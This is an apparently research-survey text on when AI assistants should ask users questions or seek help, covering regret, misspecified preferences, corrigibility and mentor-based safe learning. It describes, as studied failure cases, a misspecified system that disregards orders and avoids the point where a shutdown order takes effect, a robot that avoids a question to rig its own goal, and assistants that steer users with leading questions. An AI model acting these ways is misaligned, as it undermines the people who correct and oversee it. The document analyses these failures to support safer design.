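An answer has to be stored to be reused, and a stored answer can also be useful to people whose interests differ from the user's. Boutilier pointed out that a system could use its knowledge of someone's preferences to maximize its own profit, for example by predicting what they will buy, and that users might then want to hide their preferences. If an airline knew that a user valued the cheap flight at 100 and the early one at 80, it could raise the price of the cheap flight by almost 20 without losing the sale. De Lara's theorem applies to the airline too, so each further decision it faces about what to charge or advertise can make the profile more valuable to it but cannot make it less valuable.

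This drawback applies mainly to answers worth reusing. The assistant can delete the user's answer about tomorrow's deadline once it has booked the flight, but it must keep the seat preference for ten trips to save the full 15. If the user would give up 0.5 per trip to avoid having the answer on file, the saving falls to 10. At 1.5 per trip the saving disappears, and the user could easily be willing to give up that much if the preference revealed a medical condition.

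Information gain does not account for how private an answer is, because a bit about someone's health counts the same as a bit about their seat preference. Questions aimed at one decision usually reveal less about the user, as they did in Regan and Boutilier's random problems. An assistant that serves the same user repeatedly can also wait to ask about seats until a trip offers a choice, so a user who never takes such a trip never has to reveal the preference.

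## When the assistant's picture of the user is wrong

An assistant calculates regret from its own beliefs, so mistaken beliefs distort its estimate of a question's value. Suppose the assistant in the flight example puts the probability of a deadline at 0.001 when it is really 0.1. It values the deadline question at 80 × 0.001 = 0.08 instead of 8, so with a penalty of 3 it doesn't ask, and one user in ten loses 80. Its estimate of the question's information gain also falls, from 0.47 bits to 0.01.

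Complaints would eventually correct the assistant's estimate, but this could take a long time. If the assistant is as confident as it would be after seeing one deadline in 1,000 trips, it needs about 584 more trips, including 58 with missed deadlines, before the question seems worth asking.

Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, so an assistant that follows it still books the early flight or asks. The assistant loses that protection if it rules out a deadline altogether.

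### Preferences outside the model

Suppose a user with no deadline takes a child to school every morning, so they can't reach the airport in time for the early flight. The assistant has assumed that the early flight is worth 80 to everyone, but it is worth 0 to this user. An assistant that tolerates a maximum regret of 25 books the early flight without asking because it calculates that the user can lose at most 20, but the user actually loses 100.

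Choosing questions by information gain fails here too. A question reduces entropy only if the assistant's hypotheses differ in how likely they make a given answer. If none of them includes the school run, asking about it gains zero bits. Even an assistant that tries to learn all the user's preferences learns only about the ones on its list. Mindermann and colleagues' program had this problem when it assumed a simple weighted sum: its uncertainty fell while its regret stayed high.

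Asking for permission can catch some of these mistakes. If the assistant asks "Shall I book the 7 a.m. flight?", the user can refuse for a reason the assistant has never considered. But this only works if the assistant accepts the refusal, and it may not if it first tries to explain the refusal using the preferences it knows about.

### Orders the model can't explain

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The person giving the orders knows how much each feature of an outcome matters but sometimes makes mistakes, and the robot has to infer those weights from the orders. The paper proves that if the robot's model is right, acting on its average estimate of the weights does at least as well, on average, as always obeying. Any advantage comes from disobeying mistaken orders.

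They then simulated robots with the wrong list of features. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the right list, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose list left out some relevant features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

Suppose a user is choosing among three flights. The first is the cheapest and shortest, the third is the most expensive and longest, and the second is exactly halfway between them in price and length. The user picks the second because it is the only one with room for a cello. If the assistant's model covers only price and length, no weights on those features make the second flight better than both of the others. The assistant would treat the choice as a mistake and never follow it, however often the user repeated it.

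Milli and colleagues proposed a way for a robot to check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and counts how many it would have refused if each had been the first order it received. Because it estimates the weights by maximum likelihood (choosing those that make the orders most probable), it would follow a first order whenever some set of weights could justify it. If it would have refused many of the ten, its model is probably missing something, so it obeys every order from then on. In the simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and did not harm those with a complete list.

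Maximum likelihood also works when the robot misjudges how error-prone the person is, because the mistake multiplies every estimated weight by the same factor and leaves the best action unchanged. Averaging over the robot's whole belief is optimal when the model is right, but it does not have this protection.

### An error that no answer corrects

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered a more serious fault. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.) A system chooses between a safe action and a risky one for a person who is equally likely to be of either of two types. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where there should be a minus:

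| | Risky action, type 1 | Risky action, type 2 | Safe action, either type |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 2 | −50 | 1 |
| Utility in the faulty model | 2 | 54 | 1 |

The system treats the person's orders as evidence of their type. With the faulty model, it takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because that action looks better for both types. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person would do better not to use the system.

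With the correct model, asking about the person's type is worth 0.5. Without asking, the system takes the safe action and gets 1, and with the answer it averages 1.5. With the faulty model, the question is worth nothing, because the risky action seems best whatever the answer and so has a maximum regret of zero. A system that maximizes information gain still asks, because the answer resolves 1 bit of uncertainty. It learns the person's type correctly but takes the risky action anyway.

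A shutdown order doesn't help if the system decides whether to follow it. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the person can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action first and then shutting the system down if it disobeys. But the faulty system will avoid reaching the point where the order takes effect, if it can. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify and that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong.

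Carey also found a gap in Milli and colleagues' check. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. The person always orders the good one, so the robot predicts every order correctly and passes the check, but it then takes the bad one.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, accept that a wrong model is a problem, but doubt that strict corrigibility is desirable. A household robot that asked for approval before rinsing each plate would be useless. They prefer one that asks only when it is unsure, provided that its uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that things it considers 90% likely are true about 90% of the time. An assistant convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream would not be calibrated. It might take "please no, give me chocolate" as a sign that the user won't admit to such plain tastes.

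They also extended the off-switch game to 100 rounds. When the machine proposes a bad action and the person tells it to shut off, it stays on because it could propose something better in the next round. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" or "shut off" solves this, since "shut off" then means that no other proposal is worth hearing. An assistant that offers two flights should likewise let the user say "neither" or "stop".

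In Freedman and Gleave's examples, machines that failed to shut down usually paused or asked again, and rarely took the rejected action. This is reassuring about machines that correctly interpret their user's refusal, but it is less relevant to Carey's machine, which goes ahead because it has the wrong utilities.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) proposes separating deference from the estimate of what the user wants. The system has five separate utility components, including deference, truthfulness and success at the task, ranked in strict priority. Even if the system greatly overestimates the value of a task, that value can't outweigh deference. This is close to the permission rule, and programmers have to get a much smaller part of the system right.

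### False answers and unformed preferences

Users sometimes give wrong answers. If a user gives the wrong answer to the deadline question with probability *e*, and the assistant books accordingly, the average utility is

8(1 − e) + 72e + 90(1 − e) = 98 − 26e

The first term comes from users who have a deadline and say so, the second from users who wrongly report one, and the third from users who correctly say they have none. An assistant that doesn't ask gets 90, so asking adds 8 − 26e. If 10% of answers are wrong, asking adds 5.4. If more than about 31% are wrong, an assistant that trusts the answers does worse than one that never asks.

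Contradictory answers cause a different problem for programs that discard every utility function inconsistent with what the user has said. If the user says the cheap flight is worth more than 75 and later says it is worth less than 50, no utility functions are left. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, criticize minimax-regret methods for this. Their own program asks the user to compare two options and looks for weights that fit the answers reasonably well, even if not perfectly. In tests with inaccurate answers, it recovered from poor early choices.

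Even an accurate answer may not settle what the user wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for a machine that infers a person's goal from an action that is best under either of two goals. Suppose only one flight suits a user who wants a nonstop, while that flight and one other suit a user who wants to arrive by noon. If the two goals are equally likely and the user picks the nonstop flight, the probability that they wanted a nonstop rises only to two thirds, so an assistant that treats the choice as proof of either goal is overconfident.

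The user may also have no settled preference. Campigotto and colleagues argue that people usually can't define their preferences in advance, and discover what they want by looking at real options. They don't test this claim, but it is consistent with Handa and colleagues' finding that people's rankings of features predicted their choices poorly. For such users, asking which of two real itineraries they prefer is better than asking "How much do you mind layovers?"

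The mathematics of both regret and information gain assumes that the user's preferences, θ, exist before the assistant asks about them, but some preferences form only in response to the question. If a user forms a view on layovers only when asked, the wording of the question may affect that view, which gives the assistant some control over what it learns. The answer also may not hold for the next trip.

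### Questions that steer the user

Suppose a designer rewards an assistant for being confident in its final recommendation. The assistant can be 95% confident in a beach hotel but 60% confident in a walking route. Its user hasn't decided between the two, and has a 0.8 probability of agreeing to whichever one the assistant suggests first. If it suggests the beach first, its expected confidence is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. If it suggests walking first, its expected confidence is 0.67. It therefore learns to ask "Would you like a beach holiday?", and the user's agreement then appears to justify the recommendation.

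*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses systems that learn a goal while trying to score well on it. The main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Banking is worth 10 to a child who should be a banker, while medicine is worth only 1 to a child who should be a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

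The researchers propose two conditions that rule out this kind of behaviour. A learning process is *unriggable* if the system can't change, on average, what it will learn. Let *h* be everything that the system does and observes, and e(h) the average reward function it believes in afterwards. For every policy π,

Σ P(h | π) · e(h) = the same reward function

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world, written μ (mu), which the system's questions can reveal but not alter:

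P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The process is unriggable because the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines the child's goal.

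Armstrong and colleagues simulated this with a robot that had to walk to a parent to ask, losing 0.1 for each step. They took the mother's answer as the correct goal:

| What the parents would say | What the robot learned to do | Robot's own estimate of its score | True score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though her answer is certain | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
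| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the robot avoids a question because the answer would give it a goal that is harder to score well on. An assistant rewarded for completing bookings has a similar reason not to ask whether the user still wants to travel.

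The assistant in the flight example has no such incentive, because it applies Bayes' rule to a preference it can't change. After the more useful work question, the assistant's probability of a deadline is 0.25 for four users in ten and 0 for the rest, which averages to the original 0.1. The average must match the original probability for every question, so the assistant can't expect any question to move its belief in a particular direction.

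Assistants built on language models may not have this property. In the factual-question test of REVOIR, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the model propose new hypotheses after each reply and score them all from scratch. That procedure doesn't ensure that the new probabilities average out to the old ones. REVOIR's calculations therefore don't rule out that it steers its users, though this doesn't mean that it does.

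Armstrong and colleagues suggest defining the goal by what would have happened if the system had followed a fixed default policy. An assistant could aim to satisfy the preference its user would have expressed if asked a standard, neutrally worded question. It could still ask a leading question, but it would treat the answer only as evidence of how the user would have answered the neutral one.

This requires designers to specify in advance the default and what counts as asking. The researchers also warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Therefore, developers who want an assistant to stay correctable can't rely on the mathematics alone to prevent steering. They also need a rule against manipulation, like the one in Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility.

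### How well language models know what they don't know

Recent experiments suggest that language models often act too readily on assumptions about what a user wants. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested eight models on conversations in which a user's preferences become uncertain or change. In one conversation, a user says she likes savoury food, later mentions local bakeries, and finally says she now likes sweet things.

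People first chose between replies to 500 such dialogues. When the preference was well established, they chose a reply that simply acted on it 90% of the time. When it was uncertain, they did so only 8.5% of the time, and most of their other choices were split almost evenly among asking for missing information, checking whether the old preference still held, and offering several options.

The models adapted much less:

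| State of the preference | Model wrote a suitable kind of reply | Model recognized a suitable reply among four |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| Uncertain | 36.9% | 82.4% |
| Revised | 47.9% | 83.5% |

Guessing would score 50% on the recognition test, because two of the four replies were suitable. Even the best model, GPT-5.4, wrote a suitable kind of reply in only 62% of the uncertain cases. When the researchers told the models which kind of reply to give, the models did so 95% of the time. The models could therefore ask a question or hedge, but often didn't. The most common mistake was to act on the old preference. Instructions and worked examples in the prompt didn't reliably fix this, though training on people's choices helped.

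These results measure which reply was chosen rather than how accurate any probability was. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring beliefs. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and was then shown which one the simulated user preferred. Without fine-tuning, a model with 9 billion parameters matched the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as chance. It matched them 69% of the time after training on the user's true choices, and 84% after training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations.

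Models trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which were sometimes wrong about the user, learned more about reasoning under uncertainty than models trained on the right answers. The trained models still put more probability on their chosen flight than the ideal assistant would. An assistant that used such probabilities to decide whether a question was worth asking would probably ask too few. The models were small, though, and larger ones may do better.

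Asking a model how confident it is may not solve the problem. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may reflect learned rhetoric rather than the model's internal uncertainty, and that good calibration on one subject may not carry over to another. The paper covers factual questions, not users' preferences. None of these studies compares the probabilities a model gives for real people's preferences with how often those people actually have them.

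REVOIR performed well with the simulated user who unexpectedly brushed off a fifth of the questions. When that user could also correct answers, REVOIR with the small Llama model came within 0.004 of the information-gain version's correctness and asked about half as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues then increased the share of brush-offs to as much as 90% with the same model. REVOIR and the information-gain version kept their accuracy, while methods that relied on prompting got worse.

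But a brush-off does much less harm than a false answer. If 31% of users brush off the deadline question, the assistant can fall back on its original choice, so asking is still worth 0.69 × 8 = 5.5. Asking is worth nothing if the same share of users answer falsely. The experiment also didn't test what happens when the user's real meaning is missing from REVOIR's five hypotheses and the replies don't reveal it.

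### Finding out what is missing

An open question, such as "Is there anything else I should know about this trip?", can prompt the user to mention the school run even if the assistant has never considered it. But the assistant's own calculations will undervalue the question. REVOIR estimates a question's value by simulating one reply for each of its hypotheses, so it can't account for a reply that none of them would produce.

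A designer can correct for this by setting aside some probability for needs that aren't on the list. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the user has an unlisted need that would make the planned flight worthless, and that in this case an open question would lead to a flight worth 80. The question is worth 0.05 × 80 = 4, which exceeds a penalty of 3. The 5% is a guess, but leaving it out amounts to guessing zero. Open questions take more effort to answer than yes-or-no questions, and they help only if the assistant can add the answer to its model. Language models can do this much more easily than the elicitation programs of the 2000s, which had fixed lists of features.

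Random checks are better at finding wrong probabilities. An assistant could ask about the deadline on one trip in 20, chosen at random, even when the question isn't worth asking according to its model. If each question carries a penalty of 3, the average penalty is 0.15 per trip. After 20 checks, the chance of at least one "yes" is 88% if the true rate is 0.1, but only 2% if it is 0.001. Twenty checks take about 400 trips, which is too slow for one traveller but quick for a service with thousands of users. However, the checks would never reveal the school run, because they cover only the deadline.

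The assistant can also start with a wider set of hypotheses. Milli and colleagues' simulations support this, since extra features did far less harm than missing ones. If the early flight could be worth anything from 0 to 80, the minimax regret rises from 20 to 80, so an assistant that tolerates a regret of at most 25 has to ask a question before booking. Widening every range this way would produce many more questions, most of them unnecessary.

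An assistant could get a wider set of hypotheses by using several different language models. REVOIR gets all five of its hypotheses from the same model, which may overlook the same possibility every time. Yang and colleagues already collect answers from five different models to measure how unclear a request is, and an assistant could also draw hypotheses from those answers. They did not test whether this uncovers preferences that a single model would miss, and models trained on similar text may all miss the same ones.

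## When to ask before an irreversible action

Random checks and complaints help an assistant learn from its mistakes, but only if it gets another chance. If it deletes the only copy of a document, there is nothing left to correct, so it needs some way to recognize before acting that it should seek help.

Most theories of learning assume that no trial does permanent damage. Their goal is to make cumulative regret sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision falls towards zero. Under that assumption, a program can usually achieve this by trying every action often enough to see what works.

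### Why trial and error gives no bound

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample with two possible worlds. In the first, action *a* earns 1 in every round, while action *b* moves the agent into a state where it earns 0 forever. In the second, the effects of *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't safely test either action. If it picks its first action at random, it loses about 500 on average over 1,000 rounds and about 1,000 over 2,000, so the average loss per round never falls.

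A state like this, in which value is permanently lost, is called a trap. Researchers have usually proved regret bounds by assuming there are no traps or by letting the agent start again after each attempt. Some instead compare the agent with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in the trap incurs no further regret, since all its actions are now equally bad. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such settings eventually enter every trap they encounter.

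A single request for help solves the example, because an advisor who knows which world it is can take the first action, and the agent can see that the action is safe and repeat it. An assistant that gave the two worlds even odds would ask anyway, since the answer would raise its expected reward by half of the maximum it could get. Limiting the loss is harder when the assistant's probabilities may be wrong and it can't ask at every step.

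### Asking which changes the user allows

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) consider a robot that knows what its actions do but not which side effects its user would mind. It has to turn off a switch in another room as quickly as it safely can. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings, such as the state of a carpet or a door, into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It never changes a feature in the last group without permission, and it uses regret only to choose which of these features to ask about.

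Suppose the robot's plans take these times:

| Plan | What it changes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | Carpet | 5 |
| Move box 1 and open door 2 | Box 1, door 2 | 8 |
| Move box 2 and open door 2 | Box 2, door 2 | 10 |
| Walk around the boxes and open door 2 | Door 2 | 14 |
| Take a long detour | Nothing | 20 |

The program first works out which features could matter:

1. Find the best plan if the user allowed every uncertain change, and list the features it changes.
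2. Forbid some combination of the listed features and find the best plan again.
3. Add any new features that this plan changes to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has stopped growing and the program has covered every combination of features on it.

The first plan crosses the carpet. If that is forbidden, the next plan uses box 1 and door 2, and if box 1 is also forbidden, the next uses box 2. If the room also contains a third box and a third door that no best plan would involve, the robot never asks about them. The number of combinations doubles with each relevant feature, but the program skips any whose best plan it has already found, which is 11 of the 16 in this example.

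The robot may then interrupt the user once, to ask about at most *k* features. To score a set of features *Q*, the program imagines an adversary who picks a rival plan π′ that changes at most *k* features. The user would have allowed those changes, written F(π′), and no other uncertain ones. With V for the value of a plan,

MR(Q) = max over π′ of [V(π′) − value of the best plan that changes only features in both Q and F(π′)]

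where the best plan may also change anything the robot already has permission to change. If *k* is 2, asking about the carpet and door 2 has a maximum regret of 6 minutes. This occurs if the user would have allowed box 1 and door 2, so that the robot takes 14 minutes instead of 8. Asking about box 1 and door 2 has a maximum regret of 15, because the user might have allowed the robot to cross the carpet. Asking about the carpet and box 1 has a maximum regret of 12. The robot therefore asks about the carpet and door 2.

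Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. It matched the questions found by exhaustive search and took less computing time. A greedy method adapted from Viappiani and Boutilier was nearly as good when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but fell behind as that number rose. When the robot could ask about almost every carpet, the choice hardly mattered.

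If this robot asks a poor question, it may end up with a slow plan but not an unsafe one. Even if it were 99% sure the user didn't mind a dirty carpet, it would still ask or take another route. The design uses a permission rule to decide when to act and minimax regret to choose questions.

### When no plan is known to be safe

The first method requires a plan that is already safe, like the long detour. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops this requirement. Its robot asks questions until it finds a plan the user allows or establishes that none exists. The robot needs an estimate of how likely the user is to allow each change.

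Suppose an assistant can rearrange a trip in two ways. Both cancel a non-refundable hotel booking, but one also moves a meeting and the other gives up a train ticket. The user has a 0.5 probability of allowing the hotel cancellation and a 0.6 probability of allowing each of the other changes. If the assistant pursues the plan most likely to succeed and first asks about the change the user is most likely to accept, it asks 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the hotel first reduces the average to 1.7, because a "no" rules out both plans.

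The method scores a question by its expected progress towards either conclusion, where a "no" eliminates plans and a "yes" removes obstacles. An obstacle is a minimal set of changes that would block every plan if the user forbade them all. Here the obstacles are the hotel by itself, and the meeting and train together. The hotel question has a 0.5 chance of eliminating both plans and a 0.5 chance of removing one of the two obstacles, so it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½ = 0.75. The other questions score 0.5 each.

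In simulations with up to 14 carpets, this score and a slightly slower variant needed nearly as few questions as the best possible sequence. Computing that sequence took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets.

Both methods assume that the robot knows every effect of its actions. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers robots that don't, such as one that pushes a box across a rug without knowing that this dirties the rug. It would never ask about the rug, because as far as it knows, its plan doesn't affect the rug.

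### Delegating to an advisor

An agent that doesn't know what its actions will do can hand a decision to someone who does. In Kosoy's model, the agent can delegate to an advisor in any round and then see what the advisor does in its place. The agent starts with a finite list of *N* hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves.

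The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap. In every state, the advisor must also have a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. This ε can be small, so the advisor has to be careful but needn't be very good at the task. It follows that any action the advisor might take is safe, and the agent uses this fact to decide when to delegate:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
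2. It takes the policy's next action only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs and deletes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η (eta).

Let γ be the factor by which each round's reward counts less than the one before, which gives a horizon of about T = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Kosoy proved that, for long enough horizons, the two quantities grow at these rates:

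average regret per round: on the order of T^(−1/4)

number of delegations: on the order of T^(1/4), with high probability

If we ignore constant factors, lengthening the horizon from 10,000 rounds to 100 million raises the number of requests from 10 to 100 and lowers average regret from 10% to 1% of the highest possible reward. The constants can be large, though, and doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples the bound on regret.

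Kosoy's proof uses information gain to bound how often the agent delegates to its advisor. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so each delegation is expected to reveal some minimum amount of information. The agent's initial uncertainty is log N, so it can't keep learning that much forever. The agent delegates because an action might be a trap, and what it learns each time makes later delegations rarer.

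### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Few designers could write a finite list of hypotheses that is sure to include the truth. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, rely instead on similarity between situations. They describe each situation *x* by *n* numbers and write m(x) for the action a mentor would take in it. At step *t*, an action *y* has a probability μₜ(x, y) of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only by asking the mentor what to do. Its regret after *T* steps is

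R = Π μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − Π μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

The first product is the overall chance that the mentor's actions avoid catastrophe, and the second is the same chance for the agent's actions. The aim is for the total regret, which is the difference between the two, to approach zero as *T* grows. A low average regret per step would not be enough, because even one catastrophe is unacceptable.

The main assumption, local generalization, is that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

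|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

Still, the first theorem shows that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent whose requests become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with a perfectly safe mentor.

The proof divides situations into many small sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, and the agent asks for help 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. With L equal to 1, an average mistake has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe across all its mistakes is only about 1 in 77,000.

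The positive theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class simple enough to learn from examples. The agent occasionally asks the mentor at random and learns to predict the mentor's actions, which limits the number of mistakes. To limit the harm from each mistake, it acts on a prediction only if the mentor recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks. Regret then shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), while requests grow in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

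That agent only avoids catastrophe, which it might do by accomplishing very little. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to an agent that must also earn reward in a world with traps. They compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap is charged for everything it loses afterwards. Regret and requests both grow at most on the order of

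T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from logarithmic factors. The proof bounds the cumulative regret by T + 1 times the bound for avoiding irreversible mistakes. The second bound shrinks as *T* grows, so their product grows more slowly than *T*.

The agent therefore becomes self-sufficient, but perhaps very slowly. With one number per situation, the formula gives about 32,000 requests in a million decisions. With ten numbers, it gives about 530,000, and requests wouldn't fall to 1% of decisions until after 10⁴⁴ decisions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is barely sublinear when *n* is large, and suggest that giving the agent some initial data could improve the bound considerably.

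The mentor must show what to do in whatever situation the agent meets, but does not need to know any probabilities or explain the choice. The agent is guaranteed only to perform nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest in the earlier paper that if no reliably safe mentor exists for some use of AI, it may be better to avoid that use.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest.

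Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its worst-case estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case estimate is zero.

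Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. They also proved that it is unlikely to be the first to cause any event *E* that has never happened before, if its models are rich enough to recognize that event:

P(the agent never causes E first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

Here *w* is the initial probability of a model that matches the real world until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before *E* can rule out this model. If β is high enough to keep the model in the set, causing *E* has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

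The guarantee covers catastrophes the designers never thought to define, but it requires extreme pessimism. If *w* is 0.001, a β of 0.999 guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999. The theorem also applies to harmless novelties, which the agent will tend to leave to its mentor.

The four results compare as follows, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors:

| Result | Standard of comparison | Total regret | Requests for help | What the mentor must do |
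|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Best possible policy | T^(3/4) | T^(1/4) | Avoid all traps and sometimes act optimally |
| Plaut and colleagues, avoiding catastrophe | Mentor's safety | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | Act safely in any situation |
| Plaut and colleagues, earning reward | Mentor's reward | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Act safely and well in any situation |
| Cohen and Hutter | Mentor's reward | No rate known | Probability approaches 0, at no known rate | Avoid the catastrophe in question |

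### Help without correction

These agents ask for help when they lack grounds to act, which is part of what people want from a corrigible assistant. Expected regret is a less reliable guide when its probabilities are inaccurate, and these agents depend less on getting them right. Zhang and colleagues' first robot asks because it has no permission, and Plaut and colleagues' agents ask because a situation is unfamiliar, even when they are confident in their predictions.

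But the mentor in these three models helps only when the agent asks, and none of the models includes a person who can interrupt an agent that has stopped asking. The machine in the off-switch game had less reason to defer as it grew more confident, and in the mentor theorems the decline in requests counts as a success.

Kosoy's agent shows how this could go wrong. Suppose its threshold η is 0.005, and it assigns a probability of 0.004 to the hypothesis that a folder contains the only copy of the user's accounts. It drops that hypothesis. If the remaining hypotheses all imply that the advisor might delete the folder, the agent can delete it without asking. The bound on average regret allows for a small chance of this, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular user's accounts are safe.

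Cohen and Hutter's agent is a partial exception. They proved that as β approaches 1, the agent becomes very unlikely ever to take an action that its mentor would never take. If the mentor would always obey an order to stop, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would very probably obey it too. However, it would obey because it can't rule out a disaster, rather than because the user has the right to stop it. The necessary β also depends on *w*, which nobody knows how to calculate for a real assistant.

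### Assumptions that fail for present assistants

Zhang and colleagues' methods require a complete list of what an assistant's actions might change, but an assistant that can run programs and send messages has no such list. It also lacks a finite set of hypotheses known to include the truth. Cohen and Hutter allow an infinite set, but their agent requires too much computation except with very simple models.

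The similarity check requires a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. Plaut and colleagues call detecting unfamiliar inputs a major open problem, and *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* notes that researchers have studied it less for agents than for tasks such as image classification. Deleting a folder called "accounts-old" may look much like deleting one called "drafts-old", yet the first may hold records that exist nowhere else. In principle, a better description of the two folders would show how different they are, but to produce it, an assistant would already need most of the information it would be asking the user for.

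Users are also less dependable mentors than the theorems assume, because they may be asleep, change their minds, or approve requests without reading them. An assistant that gets no answer can wait if waiting is safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies abstention as a cautious option when rewards are unbounded.

Before an irreversible step, asking "How would you do this?" may be safer than asking "Shall I run this?", although it takes more of the user's time. The agent in the three mentor models asks the first kind of question, what the mentor would do, while assistants usually ask permission to do something they have already planned. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never have taken those actions themselves. For example, a user who would never wipe a disk might still approve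 a long script that wipes one.

Designers can still borrow the default from Zhang and colleagues without a full model of the world. They can lock tools that pay, delete, publish or send until the user permits that use, and let the assistant use regret to choose among its other questions. This protects the user only from steps the designers recognized as irreversible, so it wouldn't stop an assistant from overwriting the only copy of a file with an ordinary "save" command.
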